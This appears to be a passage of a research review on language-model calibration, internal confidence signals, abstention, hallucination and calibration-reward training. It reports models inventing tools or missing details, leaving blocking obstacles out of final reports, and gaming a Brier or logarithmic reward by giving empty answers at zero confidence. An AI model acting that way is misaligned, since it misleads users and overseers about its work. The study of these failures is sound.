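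*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar signal inside long chains of thought. The researchers took six open reasoning models, five of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and split each reasoning trace into segments wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. They used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to extract the intermediate answer from each segment and judge whether it was right. They then trained a small probe to predict that judgement from the last layer's activations at the end of the segment.

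One measure of such a probe is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a distilled 32-billion-parameter model, the AUROC on AIME was above 0.9. Across all models and tests, the probes' calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.14 on the kind of problem they were trained on. In many cases the probe needed only a weighted sum of the activations.

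The probes worked better on some tests than on others. For a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.84 on that test and 0.83 on GSM8K, but only 0.63 on logic puzzles. On AIME it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.28. The probe may have overestimated how often AIME answers were right because it was trained on easier problems.

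A probe could predict whether a model's answer would be right before the model had written it. The probe was about 65 percent accurate a tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning, compared with 79 percent at the end. Part of its early accuracy could come from recognising easy problems, which wouldn't require any information about the particular attempt.

A probe on an ordinary instruction-tuned Llama model did much worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. It may, but the reasoning model had also written out checks and alternatives before the probe read its activations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of that text.

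The researchers also used a probe to stop the reasoning once an intermediate answer looked reliable. This cut token use by up to 24 percent without reducing accuracy, so the models had kept reasoning after their activations already indicated that the answer was probably right. A probe can therefore find information in a model that the model itself uses poorly.

### Familiar names and the decision to refuse

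Interventions can test whether a model uses a signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to search the activations at the last token of each name for features that separated known names from unknown ones.

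The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on the real names "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These features were clearest in the middle layers.

The researchers next changed these features in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. Larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

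The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, which had never been trained on when to refuse. Post-training therefore seems to have attached refusals to an existing familiarity signal, much as distillation attached backtracking to a direction already present in Llama. Familiarity also affects recall. Attention heads are the parts of the network that copy information between positions, and the heads that fetch facts about a name gave the name less weight when the unknown-name feature was stronger.

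*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default and push the model towards declining. Features for known names suppress them, which lets the model answer. The circuit fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that was plausible for his field but that he had not written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal.

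The mistake occurs because the features detect whether the model recognises a name. Ferrando's experiment counted a player as "known" if the model knew two facts about the player, but the model may still not know a third. Name recognition is therefore a useful proxy for knowledge when the name is obscure, but a poor one when the question asks for an obscure fact about someone famous.

Gemma's activations also held some information about whether it would answer a particular question correctly. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature, active just before the answer, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation". They measured it only on questions the model chose to answer, so the model gave some wrong answers despite this signal.

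### Confidence and the choice to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested a broader link between confidence and abstention. They turned 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge, into four-option multiple-choice questions. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, first had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option and, in a separate run, asked the model how confident it was. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

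Low confidence in the first round strongly predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of other factors, such as the question's topic and wording. Adding stated confidence to the option probabilities improved predictions of abstention, even though stated confidence was worse than the probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect something that affects the model's choices and that the option probabilities don't fully capture.

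For the causal test, the researchers built a steering vector for Gemma from 25 questions on which it was confident and 25 on which it was not. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector could not simply represent the difference between right and wrong answers. Gemma abstained less when they added the vector and more when they subtracted it.

This is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues ranked the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option, and took the activations from the last position before Gemma answered. The direction may therefore partly encode a preference for or against choosing option 5, which would change the abstention rate even if it had nothing to do with knowledge.

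### Putting confidence into words

A model's stated confidence can disagree with the truth, which calibration measures, or with the model's own internal confidence. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls an answer faithful if the decisiveness of each statement matches the model's confidence in it. For example, a model that is unsure of Barack Obama's birth year might state firmly that he is an American politician but add "I think" to the year. If a model instead gives the same wrong year in every sample and doesn't hedge, its answer is faithful but wrong.

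Early work, such as *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), trained models to state their confidence. The paper's arithmetic examples pair each answer with an estimated chance of success, such as 44 percent for a correct answer to "What is 7 less than 58?" The paper also tested labels in place of numbers, and arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". The model could evidently learn what a label meant from the training examples alone.

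Chatbots can also state their confidence without special training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models trained with RLHF how confident they were in their answers. On three sets of questions, the stated numbers were usually better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with half the calibration error. Token probabilities were an easy baseline to beat, because preference training can make them much less calibrated.

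### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

Two studies from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts of the same size, about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked on the question, assessed its confidence and then chose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test.

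On factual questions, reasoning hardly improves accuracy, so these tests can show whether stated confidence improves for other reasons:

| Models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA calibration error | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8 | 0.129 | 51.7 | 0.297 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7 | 0.042 | 49.1 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4 | 0.084 | 64.0 | 0.246 |
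| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4 | 0.029 | 57.0 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 71.5 | 0.130 | 51.1 | 0.302 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 68.7 | 0.104 | 45.2 | 0.288 |

On NonambigQA, all three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts but better calibrated. The exact count of 33 is less certain because the published results for two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

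In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models often stated a confidence above 85 percent even when they were wrong. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and Gemini and o3-mini were the most overconfident.

The two results are compatible because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be less overconfident than an ordinary one. Yoon's own figures include calibration errors of about 0.2 to 0.3 on NonambigQA, and R1-Distill-Qwen rarely stated a confidence below 55 percent. Mei and colleagues had no matched models without reasoning training, so their study can't show whether that training helped or hurt.

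The studies disagree more directly about the effect of longer reasoning. Yoon and colleagues interrupted models at eleven points from the start to the end of their reasoning, each time asking for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as they reasoned, although their accuracy on these factual questions changed little. The ordinary models showed no such trend in calibration.

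Mei and colleagues tested o3-mini and Claude with low, medium and high reasoning budgets. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the high budget raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over the low one and cut the calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and the calibration error rose more. On questions that a model got wrong at every budget, the calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

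That last comparison needs care because when every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. Any general increase in confidence then counts as harm, even if better accuracy on other questions would justify it. The SimpleQA result doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that extra reasoning can raise confidence without adding knowledge, at least on obscure facts that a model can't work out.

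Yoon's results hint at the same limit, since adding "Wait" to make a model continue past its natural stopping point did not reliably improve calibration. Reaching the end of a normal trace may therefore have a different effect from using a larger budget. The two studies also used different models, questions and ways of asking, and all the models are now well behind the strongest systems.

Yoon and colleagues also edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to find out which parts helped. They had GPT-4.1 remove one kind of content at a time, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

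| Reasoning given to the model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered most. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but affected its ability to rank answers less, and it still gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It mostly reported either 65 or 95 percent confidence, and its answers at 95 percent were generally right.

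Models without reasoning training also became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of this style of reasoning. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from what a model writes before it states its confidence.

In Mei's study, when a fresh copy of each model reviewed the original's reasoning trace for flaws, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, but Claude became more overconfident.

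### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model's stated confidence is inaccurate, training might teach it to assess itself better. To examine what such training teaches, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without written reasoning.

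Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect linear match). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out from training, but this figure measures something different because it comes from a probe, which the researchers trained together with a small set of additional weights, rather than from the models' words. The models received plain text without a chat template, which may have put the instruction-tuned ones at a disadvantage.

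Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − H / ln(number of options)

Here H is the entropy. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.94 and each of three others 0.02. The entropy is 0.29, so the consistency is 1 − 0.29/1.39 = 0.79. The accuracy is 0.94 if B is correct and 0.02 if B is wrong, but the consistency is the same in both cases. A predictor that follows consistency therefore gives the same high confidence to a firm wrong answer as to a firm right one.

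On unfamiliar subjects, the trained models' predictions of their own accuracy tracked their consistency more closely than their actual accuracy. After training on most areas of medicine, Qwen3.5-9B predicted its accuracy in the remaining areas, such as ophthalmology. These predictions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and at 0.81 with its accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the level expected from guessing, although it scored lower than that on many questions because it repeatedly favoured the same wrong option.

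In arithmetic, by contrast, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out problems were easy multiplications that closely resembled the training problems. But when models trained on arithmetic made predictions about science or medicine, their predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the closer a question was to the training data, the more closely the prediction tended to match accuracy.

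Consistency also came first during training. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can read its consistency from its own activations for any question, but has to learn its accuracy subject by subject, as an outside observer would. Moving the probe to the middle of the network supported this distinction, because the link with consistency remained while most of the special link with accuracy in arithmetic disappeared.

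Confident errors are hard to detect because pretraining can teach a false statement as firmly as a true one. Both may then produce equally concentrated probabilities, which don't show which statement is false. Semantic confidence has the same limitation. More calibration data could help with errors in the subjects it covers, but these results give little reason to expect it to help in others. The experiment did not test whether written reasoning could expose such errors, for instance by leading the model to a contradiction.

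### Is a self-report only learned text?

A sceptic can object that a model writes "I'm 80 percent sure", like everything else it writes, because training made those tokens likely in that context. The sentence could imitate how people talk about confidence without depending on any internal estimate.

Some evidence supports this doubt. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly answered "lignite" when asked to name a brown, fibrous type of coal, but answered "no" when asked whether it knew the name. In another, the same model answered that it did not know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew. Gemma 2 likewise leaned towards "yes" when Ferrando's team asked whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name. Strengthening or weakening the name features changed this reply only slightly but strongly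 affected refusals.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found directions in activation space that made models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 express more or less uncertainty in their reasoning. They measured how often the text expressed doubt, but did not test whether the doubt was justified.

We can't tell why a model uses a phrase now just from knowing that it learned the phrase in training. People also learn the words for confidence from others. The useful test is to change the model's internal uncertainty signal while keeping the question and answer the same, and see whether its stated confidence changes.

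In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) experimented mainly with Gemma 3 27B on short factual questions. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's own answer, a line break and, a little later, a colon after which Gemma had to state its confidence. The researchers added steering vectors at different positions and layers. Steering at the line break changed the stated confidence most in layers 21 to 25, and steering one token later had no effect. Steering at the colon had the most effect in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model forms a confidence estimate as it finishes reading the answer, stores it at the line break, and retrieves it when it has to state a number or category.

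One experiment tested whether the line break was important by replacing the answer's activations with averages from other questions. Stated confidence dropped to the lowest level. Restoring only the original activation at the line break partly reversed the drop.

The strongest test swapped activations between questions. Gemma's stated confidence on a high-confidence question fell when the line-break activation was replaced with one from a low-confidence question, even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised stated confidence. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the change did not come merely from inserting an activation from another question. The stored signal also accounted for differences in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities could not explain.

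These experiments refute the strong form of the objection, at least for this model and task, because the stated confidence depended on an internal signal about the answer. They don't show that the signal is accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, so wrong answers often received higher confidence than right ones. If the signal measures how well an answer seems to fit its question, a firmly learned misconception could score as highly as a fact.

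The main experiments also prevented Gemma from reasoning before it stated its confidence. A long reasoning trace gives a model a second basis for its stated confidence, and the wording of the trace can change independently of the evidence. In Yoon's editing experiment, deleting "maybe" and "I think" raised the stated confidence while accuracy stayed almost the same.

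## Do reasoning models admit when they do not know?

A student who can't answer an exam question loses nothing by guessing if a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models are in the same position. Most tests give them one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer costs one point instead, the guess earns

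0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and abstaining becomes the better choice.

### The penalty that makes honesty pay

Let p be the chance that an answer is right and c the penalty for a wrong one. Answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p/(1 − p) is greater than c. A grader who wants answers only from models that are more than t confident should therefore set

c = t / (1 − t)

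The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 for 75 percent and 9 for 90 percent. The paper gives 2 for 75 percent, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has a threshold of zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets 8 right, and scores 68. If each wrong answer lost a point, the first model would still score 60, but the second would score only 36.

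Kalai and colleagues want the instructions in the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold for answering, because separate hallucination tests have little influence while the best-known rankings reward guessing. A model could then abstain more often when errors are penalized more heavily, and the same model could do well at every threshold.

The arithmetic is sound, but benchmarks affect models only indirectly, through developers who choose methods and versions by their scores. RLVR affects models more directly because its usual reward follows the same rule, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model abstains on half of its attempts at a problem and guesses on the other half, with a 20 percent chance of success. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. In a large group, GRPO gives each right guess an advantage of +3 and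 every other attempt −0.33. The average advantage is therefore +0.33 for guesses and −0.33 for abstentions, so training makes the model guess more often and abstain less.

When a question has no answer, every attempt gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. If RLVR makes a model less likely to abstain on such questions, the change must come from training on questions that do have answers.

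### Errors that begin in pretraining

Base models also make things up, and Kalai and colleagues explain this without reference to grading. An obscure person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that wasn't trained on the date can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 days. Those probabilities are well calibrated, but a date sampled from them will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The model will still name a date unless its training text often has "I don't know" in such places.

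Facts that occur only once in the training text indicate how many are missing altogether. If 20 percent of birthday facts occur exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced the argument, and the 2025 paper extends it to prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know". Its more general result compares writing true statements with recognising them:

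error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognising − corrections

Here "recognising" means using the model's own probabilities to separate true statements from an equal number of random false ones. One of the corrections measures the model's miscalibration, so a miscalibrated model can avoid these errors. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, but it predicts text badly. Pretraining penalises poor text prediction, but post-training need not, so Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable in finished models.

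Post-training doesn't always stop a model from guessing when it doesn't know the answer. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differing dates showed that the model was uncertain, but none of its answers expressed this.

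### Questions that can't be answered as asked

If a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight, a good reply is to ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of judgement with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, depend on recent events or leave out a necessary detail. Pointing out the problem counts as abstaining, and the main measure is how often a model abstains when it should.

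The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with the instruction-tuned models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They also abstained less on math and science problems when the researchers deleted everything but the final question, even though reasoning training had concentrated on those subjects. The models often invented the missing information. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

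Both of these reasoning models learned by SFT on another model's reasoning, so the comparison is mainly evidence about distillation. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 after each stage of its training. SFT and DPO increased abstention on most kinds of question, and RLVR then reduced it. On questions with missing details, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during SFT.

The models' reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. Written doubt is partly stylistic, so it doesn't prove that a model has recognised that it doesn't know the answer. But a system prompt describing when to abstain made both kinds of model abstain more, with little increase in unnecessary abstention, so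 at least part of the ability to recognise when to abstain had survived the training.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models less likely to admit that they don't know. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, all with answers, and rewarded only correct solutions. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30 percent of the time before training and 8 percent after. Each of the four models was tested on three sets of unanswerable questions, and in nine of those twelve tests the rate after training was 2 percent or less.

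In one example, someone erases one of several consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the model must find it from the average of the rest. The original problem said that the numbers started at 1. Without that detail, a model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers, worked through the remaining steps as if the problem were complete, and answered 37.

The choice of training problems seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 85 percent, compared with 90 percent after ordinary training. It also declined 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, but the researchers didn't test it on factual questions that have answers,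 so it may have become too reluctant to answer. Their measure counted only the exact phrase "I don't know", so it could miss a reply that explained what information was missing without using that phrase.

### Inventing a tool

An agent faces a similar choice when it lacks the tool a task requires. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests for 296 tools, such as one that looks up a restaurant's address. The model had no tools in one test and only an irrelevant one in the other. An honest model should say it can't do the task. The researchers counted how often models invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

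They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tool-use tasks, once with written reasoning before each call and once without:

| Training | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase in failure rates is associated more with the reasoning step than with reinforcement learning in general. But the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, so some of its extra failures may come from having learned more thoroughly that calling a tool earns a reward. Comparing models at equal reward would help to separate the two effects.

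Failures also increased when the researchers trained the model only on GSM8K's math problems, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause. A general decline in instruction following doesn't explain the increase either, because scores on two tests of that ability fell by less than three points after the tool training with reasoning. Yet telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the failure rate only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent.

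Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because users can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. When given an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B failed 36.2 percent of the time without reasoning and 56.8 percent with it. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 46.6 and 50.7 percent, a difference of only 12 requests. When given no tools, both models failed less than 9 percent of the time in either mode, far less often than the older Qwen2.5. A model can therefore reason at length and still decline most impossible requests.

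Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations before and after GRPO on GSM8K, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when nothing has changed. On mathematics problems the similarity stayed above 0.9 in every layer, but on the tool requests it fell below 0.75 in early and middle layers. In later layers, a simple classifier could tell correct responses from hallucinated ones with about 64 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't fully explain why reasoning training has this effect. The training might weaken a default like the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they didn't test that.

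### Where reasoning prevents errors

Yin and colleagues studied the question partly because of reports in 2025 about OpenAI's o3, which reasoned better than earlier models but seemed to hallucinate more. o3 is now far behind the best models, and other evidence from the same year suggested the opposite. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven medical tasks. Chain-of-thought prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4 percent of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were free of hallucinations 87.6 percent of the time without chain-of-thought prompting and over 97 percent of the time with it.

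That study asked models to write out their reasoning but didn't compare models before and after reasoning training, so it doesn't contradict the finding that such training reduces abstention. The 86.4 percent is the share of comparisons in which errors fell significantly, not the size of the reduction.

The kind of task explains much of the remaining difference. Reasoning helps when the prompt and the model's knowledge contain enough to work out the answer. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one. In the medical study, physicians attributed 64 to 72 percent of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge, so many of the errors were of a kind that better reasoning could correct. Reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the model never learned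 or a dog's weight that the prompt doesn't give. In those cases, more reasoning can help only if it leads the model to notice what is missing.

### How the measure changes the result

The same change in a model can also look like an improvement or a decline, depending on what researchers count. In this invented example, training makes a model more accurate and less willing to abstain on 100 factual questions:

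| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 25 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 29% | 26% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 40% | 83% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 per error | 30 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 per error | −130 | −155 |

After training, the answers the model gives are slightly more reliable, but it is much worse at admitting ignorance, because it now guesses wrongly on 25 of the 30 questions it can't get right. Which version ranks higher also depends on which of the two penalties is used. The trained model is better for casual trivia, but the original is better for advice where a mistake has serious consequences.

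AbstentionBench's main measure and the refusal rates of Shi and colleagues cover only questions on which a model should abstain. Measuring both the loss on these questions and any gain on answerable ones requires testing both kinds.

### Scores in late 2026

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models independently, introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it, so answering improves the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above zero.

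Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of questions a model answers wrong from the percentage it answers right. On an early 2026 edition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 56 percent of the questions right and had a net score of 16, so it answered about 40 percent wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 55 percent right but scored 33, so it answered only 22 percent wrong. The newer model was no more accurate, but it declined to answer many of the questions that its predecessor would have got wrong.

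Later in the year GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 and answered 79 percent of the questions correctly. This implies that it answered about 12 percent incorrectly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9 percent.

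The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't right. Fable 5.2 had the best net score, but its hallucination rate works out to about 12/21, or 57 percent. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4 percent. Neither had a net score above 64, and because they made so few errors, neither can have been right on more than about 66 percent of the questions. They answered fewer questions correctly than Fable but were much better at declining the ones they couldn't answer.

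Which is preferable depends on how serious an error is. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 percent would score 50 − 9 × 2 = 32 even if it answered only half of the questions correctly. Fable might abstain more if it were told of the higher penalty in its instructions, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to measure this behaviour.

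A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself, though. The next lowest, 8 percent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters and so presumably gets its low rate by declining most of the questions.

Fable 5.2 didn't make more errors when it reasoned more. Between its high and maximum effort settings, right answers rose from 77 to 79 percent and the net score from 64 to 67, so wrong answers stayed at about 12 or 13 percent. This differs from the pattern in s1.1, which was tested on different questions. Without scores from before and after reasoning training, we can't tell whether such training still makes models less likely to abstain, but these results show that a strong model can still decline to answer after it.

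### Obstacles left out of the report

Admitting a failure on a long task is different from admitting ignorance of a fact. If an agent tries to open a file and gets an error because the file doesn't exist, it has the relevant information but may still leave the missing file out of its final report.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a broken search tool among its tests of deceptive interactions with users.

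The incentive may resemble the one in factual tests. If a grader sees only the final report, a polished account of finished work can score higher than an honest account of partial work. OpenAI's comparison doesn't test that explanation. It also can't show that reasoning training caused the omissions, because GPT-6 Astra is a reasoning model. Instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A model's tendency to report obstacles therefore depends partly on the harness, and the same model may report fewer obstacles to a user who runs it without those instructions.

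## Can models be trained to state how sure they are?

The usual RLVR reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and it does not depend on any confidence the model states. Developers can change this by adding a score for the stated confidence. They have to choose the score carefully, because training will raise it in any way that works, including ways that make the answers worse.

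### A reward for honest confidence

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what happened. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score, as with the Brier score and cross-entropy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to RLVR and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. It then earns

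reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one costs q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the best policy is to state the true probability, which gives a reward of p². Because p² rises with p, a more accurate answer still gets a higher reward.

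When p = 0.6, a model that states 0.6 earns 0.36 on average. Claiming certainty earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, and stating 0.3 earns 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. When p = 0.8, a model that states 0.8 earns 0.64.

### How a model can game the reward

The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that states the true probability p that its answer is right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 at p = 0.6. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made its calibration perfect but its accuracy zero. Accuracy stayed at 62 percent when they let this reward change only the analysis and the confidence, not the answer.

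A reward of 1 for correctness is enough to prevent this with the Brier score, whose penalty never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. A wrong answer costs −ln(1 − q), which is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 9.2 at 0.9999. With this penalty, stating the true probability earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 this comes to −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence again earns a higher reward. A real attempt does better only when p is above about 0.65. A larger reward for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it.

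Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a small guessing game. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one, or it could give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. When trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4 percent of the time and its calibration error was 0.02. The logarithmic score caused no such collapse on ordinary factual questions, so the danger seems greatest when a model is usually unsure. Accuracy on the factual questions was 59.5 percent with the logarithmic score and 62.1 percent with the Brier score.

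### What RLCR achieved

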